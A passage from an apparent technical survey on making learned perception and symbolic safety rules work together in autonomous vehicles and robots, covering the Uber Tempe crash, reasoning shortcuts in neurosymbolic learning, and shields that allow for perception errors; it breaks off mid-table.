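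| Conflicting assumptions | Each part expects another to handle the case, or two parts act at once | Nobody acts for a while, or commands clash |

*DrivingBench* (2026) tested whether models that take images and text could drive a real Toyota Corolla through a course marked with cones, and it includes a clear case of a wrong symbol. In one attempt, the model wrongly used a cone's colour to identify which edge of the course it marked. Its command kept the car neatly between the cones it had identified as the left and right edges. Errors in reading the boundary affected 8 of the 11 attempts, and only one attempt succeeded.

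Categories can be missing because the interface is too narrow. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that an object detector in a driving system typically passes on only a box and a label, without the surrounding scene. A person waiting at the kerb and a person about to run after a ball are both labelled "pedestrian", so no rule can treat them differently.

At each step, the taxiing robot's program keeps only the most probable label and discards the confidence values. If the network gives "on the line" 51% and "far right" 49%, the shield receives only "on the line" and allows the robot to go straight. Sending the percentages too would help only if the rules used them and the percentages were accurate.

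A correct measurement can become wrong by the time it arrives. If the car in the braking example starts braking 0.2 seconds late, it travels another 3 metres before slowing and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. Delays also matter at lower speeds. *DrivingBench* lists latency among the causes of its failed attempts, and its car moved at little more than walking pace.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs. The account below comes from the agency's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

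Uber's system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then gave most objects a goal, such as following their lane, and predicted their path from that goal and their earlier positions. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 70 km/h, and the woman was walking towards that lane from the left. The log shows the following:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
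|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

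The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, when she was about 107 metres away. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, so the symbols in the log are wrong throughout.

Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the system gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was over 100 metres away. It could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of a block, because it trained its human operators to watch for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

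The most damaging fault was probably that the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the system predicted that she would stay still. Once it had kept the same label for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like a vehicle or bicycle. Over four seconds of sensor data showed her walking steadily towards the car's path, but the system never combined those data to predict her path.

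The loss of history also left too little time for an ordinary stop. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 49 metres away when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. If the system had predicted the crossing even when the label first changed, the car could probably have stopped in time without an emergency manoeuvre.

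It is harder to establish whether information about confidence was lost between the modules. The repeated label changes were evidence that the labels were unreliable, but the NTSB describes a path prediction based on labels, goals and earlier positions, and doesn't mention a confidence value.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. The system classed this as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, holding back its braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, so by design it didn't brake hard. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h. That alert is the clearest **late message**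 in the case, because nobody can react to an alarm in 0.2 seconds.

These rules contained conflicting assumptions about who would brake. Uber's system left emergencies to the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one of two braking commands. The operator and both systems could each have braked, but none did before the impact. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the others.

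Uber included the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, which can also cause crashes. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them. Acting can also be the wrong default, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023. The wait probably made less difference than the lost history. If Uber's car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 56 km/h, because the braking built up so slowly.

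Uber's later changes closely match these classes. The revised system keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber dropped action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it can only make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking builds up. It also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities between their two systems, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber reported that in a simulation the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber tested all the changes together, so it is unclear from this result which mattered most.

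The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone, rather than the interface, as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB also doesn't say whether a neural network or hand-written code assigned the labels, chose the goals or predicted the paths in Uber's system. It says only that developing automated driving relies on machine learning. The one-second wait and the braking limits look like explicit rules, and the labels look like the output of a trained classifier, but these are guesses. The crash is therefore good evidence of how interfaces fail in a modular driving system, but weaker evidence about neural-symbolic designs in particular.

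### A checklist for an interface specification

Werling and colleagues observe that many software faults come from poor or incorrect specifications rather than programming mistakes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the specification for the boundary between learned and symbolic parts to cover much more than the data format, including vocabulary, units, timing, confidence, the origin of each value and the treatment of unknowns. The list below combines their items with the failures above. Engineers can turn several of the entries into formal contracts between modules, but writing even a plain document makes two teams compare their assumptions.

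1. **Vocabulary.** Define every label in terms that someone could measure, and check that the rules cover each one, including "other". If "on the line" means within 1 metre of the centreline, write that down.
2. **Units and reference points.** State where each measurement starts. If the network measures the gap from a sensor 2 metres behind the front bumper and the rule assumes the bumper, every gap is 2 metres too long.
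3. **Error limits.** Give a separate limit for each direction of error and the share of cases that may exceed it. Name the module that subtracts the margin, or both teams may leave it to the other.
4. **Confidence.** Explain what the number means, how the team checked it, and what the rules do when it is low.
5. **Unknowns.** Provide a way to report "can't tell" that differs from "nothing there". An empty list of obstacles could mean a clear road or a blocked camera.
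6. **History.** Specify which earlier observations travel with an object and for how long. They should survive a change of label.
7. **Timing.** Attach the time of measurement to every value, set a maximum age, and say what happens to older values.
8. **Origin.** Record which sensors, processing steps and software versions produced each value. If two checks share a source, don't multiply their failure rates.
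9. **Operating conditions.** List the light, weather and speeds in which the error limits hold, and what the network reports outside them.
10. **Responsibility.** For each kind of emergency, name the one part that acts, how long the others wait for it, and who takes over if it does nothing. If a person is on the list, allow enough time for them to notice and respond. Decide in advance which command wins when two arrive together.
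11. **Changes.** Zheng and colleagues recommend giving the specification version numbers and updating it along with the network, its training data and the conditions of use. A team that installs a new network should measure the error limits again before relying on the old margins.

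## Checking that learned symbols mean what the rules assume

An interface specification can define "pedestrian" precisely, but the definition doesn't help if the network learned to use that symbol for something else. Marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images takes a lot of work, so researchers usually label only the final answer, such as "stop" or "go", and train the network through the rules. The network can then learn any meanings for the symbols that produce the right answers in training, even wrong ones. Researchers call these wrong meanings reasoning shortcuts.

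### Pedestrians reported as red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car to explain the problem. In ordinary driving, the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The training data are dashcam images labelled with the correct action. Suppose the network learns to output "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". Later, the manufacturer adds a rule that in an emergency the car should go if there is no pedestrian.

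| Actually in view | Network reports | Ordinary rule gives | Emergency rule gives | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

In ordinary driving, the car does the right thing in all four situations, so no dashcam image labelled "stop" or "go" can show that anything is wrong with this network. More images wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination. The emergency rule is also sensible, but combined with this network it makes the car drive at people.

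Many other wrong meanings fit the same data. Three of the four situations lead to "stop", and the network could report each of them as any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give the right answer in every ordinary case. Only one of these is the intended mapping, and 15 would make the car drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of emergency.

A shortcut also makes explanations and proofs misleading. If an engineer checks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the recorded reason is "red light". A proof that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian would hold, but only because this network never reports one.

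### What makes a shortcut possible

Let $g$ be the true symbols in a situation, $\alpha(g)$ the symbols the network reports, and $\beta$ the function by which the rules turn symbols into an answer. The mapping $\alpha$ is a shortcut if it differs from the intended one and

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

In other words, a shortcut changes the symbols but leaves every training answer correct. Four factors determine whether one exists:

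- The rules. If each combination of symbols had its own answer, a wrong combination would give a wrong answer. "Pedestrian or red light" gives three combinations the same answer.
- The data. Suppose a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read all four digits correctly.
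- The class of networks. Take two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, where the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads both images together has 16 valid mappings. If it has to read each image separately, in the same way, only two remain: the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1.
- The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. If it includes a penalty for failing to redraw the image from the symbols, the network can't give two different digits the same name, though it can still swap them.

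The number of shortcuts grows very quickly with the number of combinations that share an answer. If $M$ combinations share an answer, a network that reads the whole scene at once can map them among themselves in $M^M$ ways. For example, if the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", which gives $7^7$ = 823,543 valid mappings.

These counts don't show how often training produces a shortcut, since a network could also learn the intended meaning by luck. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they list many experiments in which shortcuts appeared under standard training conditions.

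### Counting the valid mappings

A team can look for shortcuts before it trains anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search as a puzzle for a logic solver: find every assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. Their first example has images of the digits 0 to 3, and the network must give each digit a different number from 0 to 3. Training supplies two facts. The numbers for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the numbers for 1 and 2. Eight assignments fit:

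| Number given to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first row is correct, so the other seven are shortcuts. Fixing the meaning of one digit always leaves two rows, because every number appears twice in every column. Fixing the meanings of two digits can be enough to identify the correct row. If the team establishes that 0 means 0, only the first two rows remain, and it can then rule out the second by checking what 1 means.

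Checking whether two symbols could trade places can miss a mix-up that involves more than two. In another of their examples, the network assigns 0, 1 and 2 to three kinds of image, and the rules require only that each number be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but replacing each number with the next one, and 2 with 0, doesn't.

In the worst case, deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is extremely hard for a computer, but the solver took only about half a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. When each output had to have a different meaning, two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts and two had one each. The two tasks with geometric shapes had 3,455 and 5,759, and both driving tasks reached 10,000, where the solver stopped counting. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each driving and shape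 task, so the full training data might rule out many of these shortcuts.

They also wrote a program that removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The digit tasks needed this for only one or two outputs. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images, needed it for all 21 of the network's outputs, so the rules did not reduce the work of establishing what each symbol means in that task.

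### Testing a trained network

The most direct test of a trained network is to label the symbols in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's outputs. A confusion matrix shows how often the network outputs one symbol when another is correct. It would expose the faulty driving network immediately, because every pedestrian would appear under "red light". This test needs far fewer labels than training does, but the sample has to include the situations that matter, such as pedestrians at night.

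A single summary number can miss the problem. One published measure, concept collapse, records how far a network merges different symbols into one. It detects a network that labels everything a red light, but it gives a perfect score to a network that consistently swaps two labels, because no symbols have merged.

Without any labels, a team can train several networks from different starting points and compare their symbols. If they all give the right final answers but disagree about the symbols, at least some have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the symbols are correct, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

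### Labels, rules and extra tasks

The obvious remedy is to label the symbols during training too, but this can be expensive, and labelling only some of them may not work. A network that reads the whole scene at once could learn the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. With 21 yes-or-no symbols, there are about 2.1 million combinations. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get some basic visual concepts wrong. If the system learns its rules as well as its symbols, correct symbol labels don't guarantee correct rules.

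Another option is to change the rules so that they treat the confused symbols differently. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red and a green light can't appear together. Reporting a pedestrian as a red light would then break a rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This requires no labels, but it does require expertise, and the new rule has to be true. At a large junction, a camera may well capture a red light for one lane and a green light for another. A network that processes the whole scene at once could also satisfy the new rule by not reporting the green light. Some tasks, such as addition, have fixed rules, so this option isn't available for them.

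Training on several tasks that share symbols is often more practical. Take the two digit examples from before, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and a network that reads each image separately as any digit from 0 to 9. The number of valid mappings depends on which answers the training data include:

| Answers in the training data | Valid mappings |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
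| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and product rule out every mapping except the intended one, but swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither. Shortcuts are easy to miss by hand even in a tiny example, which is a good reason to use a solver.

For the car, the second task could be the emergency rule itself. Training on the correct actions in both ordinary driving and emergencies would reduce the 27 mappings to four, all of which report every pedestrian. The four would differ only in whether they also report a red light correctly when a pedestrian is present. The team would need images labelled with the correct emergency action and would have to anticipate the emergency rule before training.

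### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found a way to get much more out of a few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in space. The prototype for a symbol is the average position of its labelled images. The network then assigns probabilities to symbols by distance:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

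where $d_c$ is the distance from image $x$ to the prototype of symbol $c$. For example, if the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "4" and 3 to the one for "9", and all others are far away, the image is a 4 with a probability of 88%. Rules and labelled examples therefore both affect how training moves every unlabelled image. In an ordinary network, the labels directly affect only the images that have them.

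The researchers added prototypes to several existing systems, including DeepProbLog, which combines a network with probabilistic logic. They labelled one image per symbol for a digit task and a task with coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images with all 21 symbols, which is 2,646 yes-or-no labels. As a comparison, they pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies in the digit and shape tasks. The table gives F1 scores for the symbols:

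| Task | DeepProbLog | With pretraining | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Real driving images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The digit result is impressive for ten labelled images. On shapes, prototypes barely beat pretraining. On driving, the score doubled but stayed far too low for a safety rule to depend on. It also varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. The method assumes that images of the same symbol form a separate cluster. This is plausible for handwritten digits, but pedestrians in street scenes vary much more in size, position and background.

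Every symbol also needs a labelled example. In the shape task, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one shape or colour had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested other remedies on the digit task. With DeepProbLog, penalizing the network for failing to redraw the image gave a score of 0.07. Encouraging it to use all the symbols gave 0.01, as did labelling every image of a 4 or a 9. Combining all three gave 0.98, slightly better than prototypes. In a system trained with the semantic loss, however, the same combination gave only 0.35, while prototypes gave 0.98. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including symbol labels and prototypes, removed all the shortcuts.

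### Differentiable logic programming

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tried to prevent shortcuts by connecting the rules more directly to the network's outputs. Their method, MatLP, stores the rules in a matrix. Each row is a rule, and the columns are statements such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", along with their negations. If a rule has $n$ conditions with degrees of truth $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the method computes how far they hold together as

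$$\max\bigl(0,\; w_1 + \dots + w_n - (n-1)\bigr)$$

Two conditions that are 0.9 and 0.8 true combine to 0.7, while conditions that are 0.5 and 0.4 true combine to zero. When the network breaks a rule, the error signal goes directly to the outputs that appear in the rule.

The main test used pairs of images of the digits 0 to 4, with each pair labelled only with its sum. At first, training included four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine 0 and 1 but also fit two wrong readings of the other digits, such as reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3. The researchers then added more sums and measured how many digits each system read correctly, averaging over ten runs with 10,000 training examples each.

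| Sums in training | MatLP | NeurASP | Logic Tensor Network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 19.1% | 0.2% |

A score of 41% is about what a network would get by reading every 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit wrongly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes the last shortcut, because the digit 2 must then be read as 2, which also fixes the meanings of 3 and 4. Even then, MatLP misread almost a third of the digits. So training may still not find the right meaning when a solver has found that no shortcut exists. DeepProbLog scored well below the 20% expected from guessing, even where only the correct mapping fits, which suggests that something else went wrong in its training or set-up.

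MatLP may also have had extra information. The paper's sample rules for MatLP allow only 2 + 3 for a sum of 5, while NeurASP's rules also allow 3 + 2 and 4 + 1. The paper calls the MatLP rules illustrative, so the experiment may not have used them in this form.

A second test covered another way to satisfy a rule without learning its meaning. The researchers removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9. A system trained with the semantic loss did this for every test image and recognised none of the 6s. MatLP recognised 92% of them, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 98%. On a different collection of handwritten digits, MatLP fell to 42% and DeepStochLog to 57%. A car trained with the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" could similarly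 satisfy it by learning not to report pedestrians.

No system was best throughout. When the training answer was the remainder after dividing the sum by 9, DeepProbLog classified 89.5% of digits correctly and MatLP 63.5%. But MatLP trained much faster, taking about 2.4 minutes on 25,600 examples, compared with 52 minutes for DeepProbLog. All these tests used small images of single digits, so they provide little evidence about street scenes.

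### Networks that signal ambiguity

A team that can't remove every shortcut can still try to find out which symbols are unreliable. An ordinary network's confidence is a poor guide, because it tends to be very high even for symbols with the wrong meaning. A method called BEARS trains a group of networks that all give correct final answers, with an added loss term that pushes them towards different meanings for the symbols. The networks agree on a symbol if the training data determine its meaning, and otherwise averaging their predictions gives a low confidence. For an image of a pedestrian, half the networks might predict a pedestrian and the other half a red light, so each symbol gets 50%.

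The interface has to preserve the link between those two numbers. Every network in the group reports something that requires the car to stop. But if the rule module receives "pedestrian 50%, red light 50%" and treats the two as independent, it calculates a 25% chance that neither is there. A newer method, NeSyDM, can represent such links because it trains a single network to fill in the symbols over several steps. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS at recognising symbols in unfamiliar data.

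BEARS needs about five to ten networks, which multiplies the computing needed for training and, unless the team combines the networks afterwards, for running them in the vehicle. Neither method corrects a symbol's meaning. They are mainly useful for choosing which symbols people should label next, and in experiments this required fewer labels than ordinary ways of choosing.

### When shortcuts are harmless or absent

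A shortcut does no harm if the system only needs the final answers it was trained on. Marconato and colleagues describe a simulated agent that has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The order of the pickaxe and gem doesn't matter, so the agent can confuse their names and still complete the task. It would fail only if someone reused its symbols for a new task, such as fetching the gem alone. Safety controllers are more exposed to this failure because engineers often want to add rules later.

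The problem largely disappears when every training image is labelled with the symbols themselves. The taxiing networks, for example, learned from images taken at known positions and headings. Such a network can't learn to use "far left" to mean "far right", because training would penalise the mistake directly. It can still misclassify images, as TaxiNet's errors far from the line show.

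## Making enforcement allow for perception errors

Even a network that has learned the right meaning for every symbol will misclassify some images. A designer can give the shield a measure of the network's uncertainty, so that the shield also blocks actions that would be dangerous if the most probable label were wrong. The methods below all start from a shield for known states, like the one computed earlier for the taxiing robot, and change its input.

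### Reporting a set of possible states

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, which makes a network output a set of answers instead of a single one. If $C(x)$ is the set for image $x$ and $s$ is the true state, then

$$P(s \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the designer chooses $\alpha = 0.05$, the sets contain the true state at least 95% of the time. This works for any network, because a poor network gets larger sets. But the new images must be exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter.

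A standard version has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 15% of their 5,500 images, or 825.
2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. A high score means a bad misreading.
3. Sort the $N$ scores from low to high and take number $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff. For 825 images and 95% confidence, this is the 785th.
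4. For a new image, report every answer whose own score is at or below the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 0.9, the network outputs every position with a probability of at least 10%. In the earlier case of 51% for "on the line" and 49% for "far right", it outputs both.

The shield allows only the actions that are acceptable in every state in the set:

$$\hat\Delta(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Delta(s)$$

Here $\Delta(s)$ contains the actions that the original shield allows in state $s$. The table applies this rule to a robot facing straight ahead, using the simplified risks from the section on shields:

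| Reported positions | Allowed at a risk threshold of 0.1 | Allowed at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| On the line | all three actions | all three actions |
| On the line, far right | go straight, turn left | turn left |
| Far left, far right | go straight | nothing |

In the bottom right-hand cell, no turn is guaranteed to be safe. The robot could be on either side, and the safe turn on one side leads off the taxiway on the other.

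Scarbro and colleagues combined three confidence levels (95%, 99% and 99.5%) with three risk thresholds in their 15-state model of the taxiway. They calculated how often the robot would fail and how often it would get stuck in runs of up to 30 steps. Higher confidence reduced failures but left the robot stuck more often, and part of the reduction arose because a robot that gets stuck early cannot fail later. At 95% confidence, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield, which receives only the best label, but at the higher levels it completed fewer.

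The sets can grow abruptly at high confidence. At 99.5%, the cutoff is the 822nd of 825 scores, so it depends on a few of the images the network read worst. If the network gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.2% on the image at the cutoff, every later set will include all answers with a probability of at least 0.2%.

The coverage formula also guarantees less than a designer might assume. The robot needs a set of positions and a set of headings. If each has 95% coverage, the pair is guaranteed only 90% coverage, because either set can miss. Coverage for single images does not guarantee the same coverage over a whole run. If misses were independent, 20 sets with 95% coverage would all contain the true state in only 36% of runs.

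*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) handles long runs by calibrating on complete runs. The score for each run is the largest error in the state estimate during it. With 99 calibration runs and 95% confidence, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that were 2 metres, the braking rule described earlier could subtract 2 metres from every reported gap, and the margin would be large enough throughout at least 95% of new runs. The team needs to know the true state during calibration, for instance from a survey instrument, and new runs must come from the same controller in the same surroundings.

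Scarbro and colleagues don't yet have a safety guarantee for their conformal shield. They want to prove that an allowed action stays within the risk threshold with probability $1-\alpha$. The proof would be straightforward if the calibration images resembled what the shielded robot sees, but they collected them by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. For future work, they suggest calibrating, driving the shielded robot in simulation to collect new images, and calibrating again.

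### Using earlier images

The conformal shield treats each image on its own, which wastes information. In the taxiing model, no single action can move the robot from the centreline to the far right. If the robot was certainly on the centreline one step ago, the 49% for "far right" must be a mistake.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of information without probabilities. Its support-based shield keeps a list of the states the system could be in. After each action, the shield adds every state the action could have led to, then removes every state that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if, for every list that could result, some strategy is still certain to avoid all bad states.

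To build such a shield, a designer only has to know which transitions and observations are possible. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality. With this knowledge, the shield offers an absolute guarantee that holds even while a policy is still learning. A shield that only avoids bad states can still block every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the system can reach a goal, which rules out dead ends.

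The list's weakness is that it treats a state with a 49% probability the same as one with 0.01%. A network like TaxiNet occasionally confuses positions that need opposite commands, so the lists soon contain states with no safe action in common. The number of possible lists also doubles with each added state, from 32,767 for 15 states to about $10^{15}$ for 50, although many never occur. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of the lists by splitting the shield into smaller shields.

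The alternative is to keep the probabilities in a belief, which assigns a probability to each state given all actions and observations so far. After each action, the controller uses the motion model to predict the new probabilities, then corrects them with Bayes' rule when the next image arrives. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) feeds an image classifier's probabilities into this correction. If the classifier is overconfident, the belief will be too, so the method also includes ways to handle an imprecise classifier.

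### Error rates as intervals

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal, takes the error rates from labelled test images and allows for the fact that a limited number of images gives only approximate rates. The method works like this:

1. For each true state, count how often the network reports each label.
2. Turn each count into a confidence interval. TaxiNet reported "on the line" for 152 of 398 images taken from the far left, or 38%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 33% to 43%. With 15 out of 40 images, it would run from about 23% to 54%.
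3. After each action and label, work out every belief that is consistent with the history and with some choice of error rates inside the intervals.
4. For each action, add up the probabilities of the states in which the original shield allows it. Do this for the least favourable belief, and allow the action if the total is at least a threshold $\beta$.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of possible beliefs and $b(s)$ the probability that belief $b$ gives to state $s$, the shield allows action $a$ when

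$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \; \sum_{s:\, a \in \Delta(s)} b(s) \;\ge\; \beta$$

Computing $\mathcal{B}$ exactly soon becomes impossible, because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with the length of the run. The software therefore keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability, and solves a small optimisation problem for each limit at every step. The resulting region contains every belief in $\mathcal{B}$ and some impossible ones, so the shield may block more actions than necessary, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

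Scarbro and Mangal illustrate one update with two states. To give their numbers a meaning, suppose that a robot is waiting at a crossing that is either clear or blocked, and that this doesn't change between images. So far, the probability that the crossing is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reports "clear". The labelled data give these intervals:

| True state | Network reports "clear" | Network reports "blocked" |
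|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Blocked | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Each row has to add up to 1, which narrows the intervals. When the crossing is clear, the network reports "clear" at least 70% of the time. It also reports "blocked" at least 10% of the time, so it can report "clear" at most 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, it reports "clear" 20% to 40% of the time when the crossing is blocked.

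Let $b$ be the earlier probability that the crossing is clear, $w_1$ the rate of "clear" reports at a clear crossing, and $w_2$ the rate at a blocked one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$b' = \frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1 + (1-b)\,w_2}$$

This is lowest when $b$ and $w_1$ are as small as possible and $w_2$ is as large as possible:

$$b'_{\min} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

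The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$b'_{\max} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.87$$

If driving on is safe only when the crossing is clear, the action's worst-case score is 0.54, and a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the middle of every interval would compute a probability of 0.73 and let the robot drive on. A support-based shield would block the action however likely the crossing was to be clear, because it could still be obstructed.

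A second "clear" report would raise the lower limit to 0.67, and the robot could drive on. This assumes that the network's errors in the two images are independent once the true state is fixed, which is doubtful for a stationary camera. If glare caused the first misreading, it will probably cause the second, and confidence will rise without new evidence.

### What the guarantee promises

Suppose that an action allowed by the original shield keeps the system in a safe set of states with probability at least $\gamma$. The interval shield picks such an action with probability at least $\beta$, so each step is safe with probability at least $\beta\gamma$. Over $H$ steps,

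$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

This bound shrinks quickly. In Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing model $\gamma$ is 1, and the runs last 20 steps:

| Threshold $\beta$ | Guaranteed share without failure | Simulated share without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4% | 56.5% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 66% |

The bound is so low partly because the proof treats every action the original shield would have blocked as an immediate failure. To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, a designer would need a threshold of about 0.997, and the robot would probably get stuck much more often at that level. Stuck runs count as safe in both columns.

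The guarantee also requires every interval to contain the true error rate. With 15 states and 15 labels, there are 225 rates, so a team using the paper's general method needs about 99.98% confidence in each interval to be 95% confident in all of them at once. At that level, the interval for TaxiNet's far-left images would widen to roughly 29% to 48%. Scarbro and Mangal used intervals at the 5% level in their main experiments. If that level applies to each interval separately, several of the 225 could miss the true rate, and confidence in the whole table would be far below 95%.

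### Results of the simulated runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in 200 simulated runs per setting. A trained policy proposed the actions, and when the shield blocked one, the program picked an allowed action at random. A better choice of replacement might have lowered the failure rates. In the obstacle task, a robot moves through a grid of 49 cells, but the network has only three labels for the robot's position.

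The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck or finished, with each shield set to the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Stuck | Finished | Obstacles: failed | Stuck | Finished |
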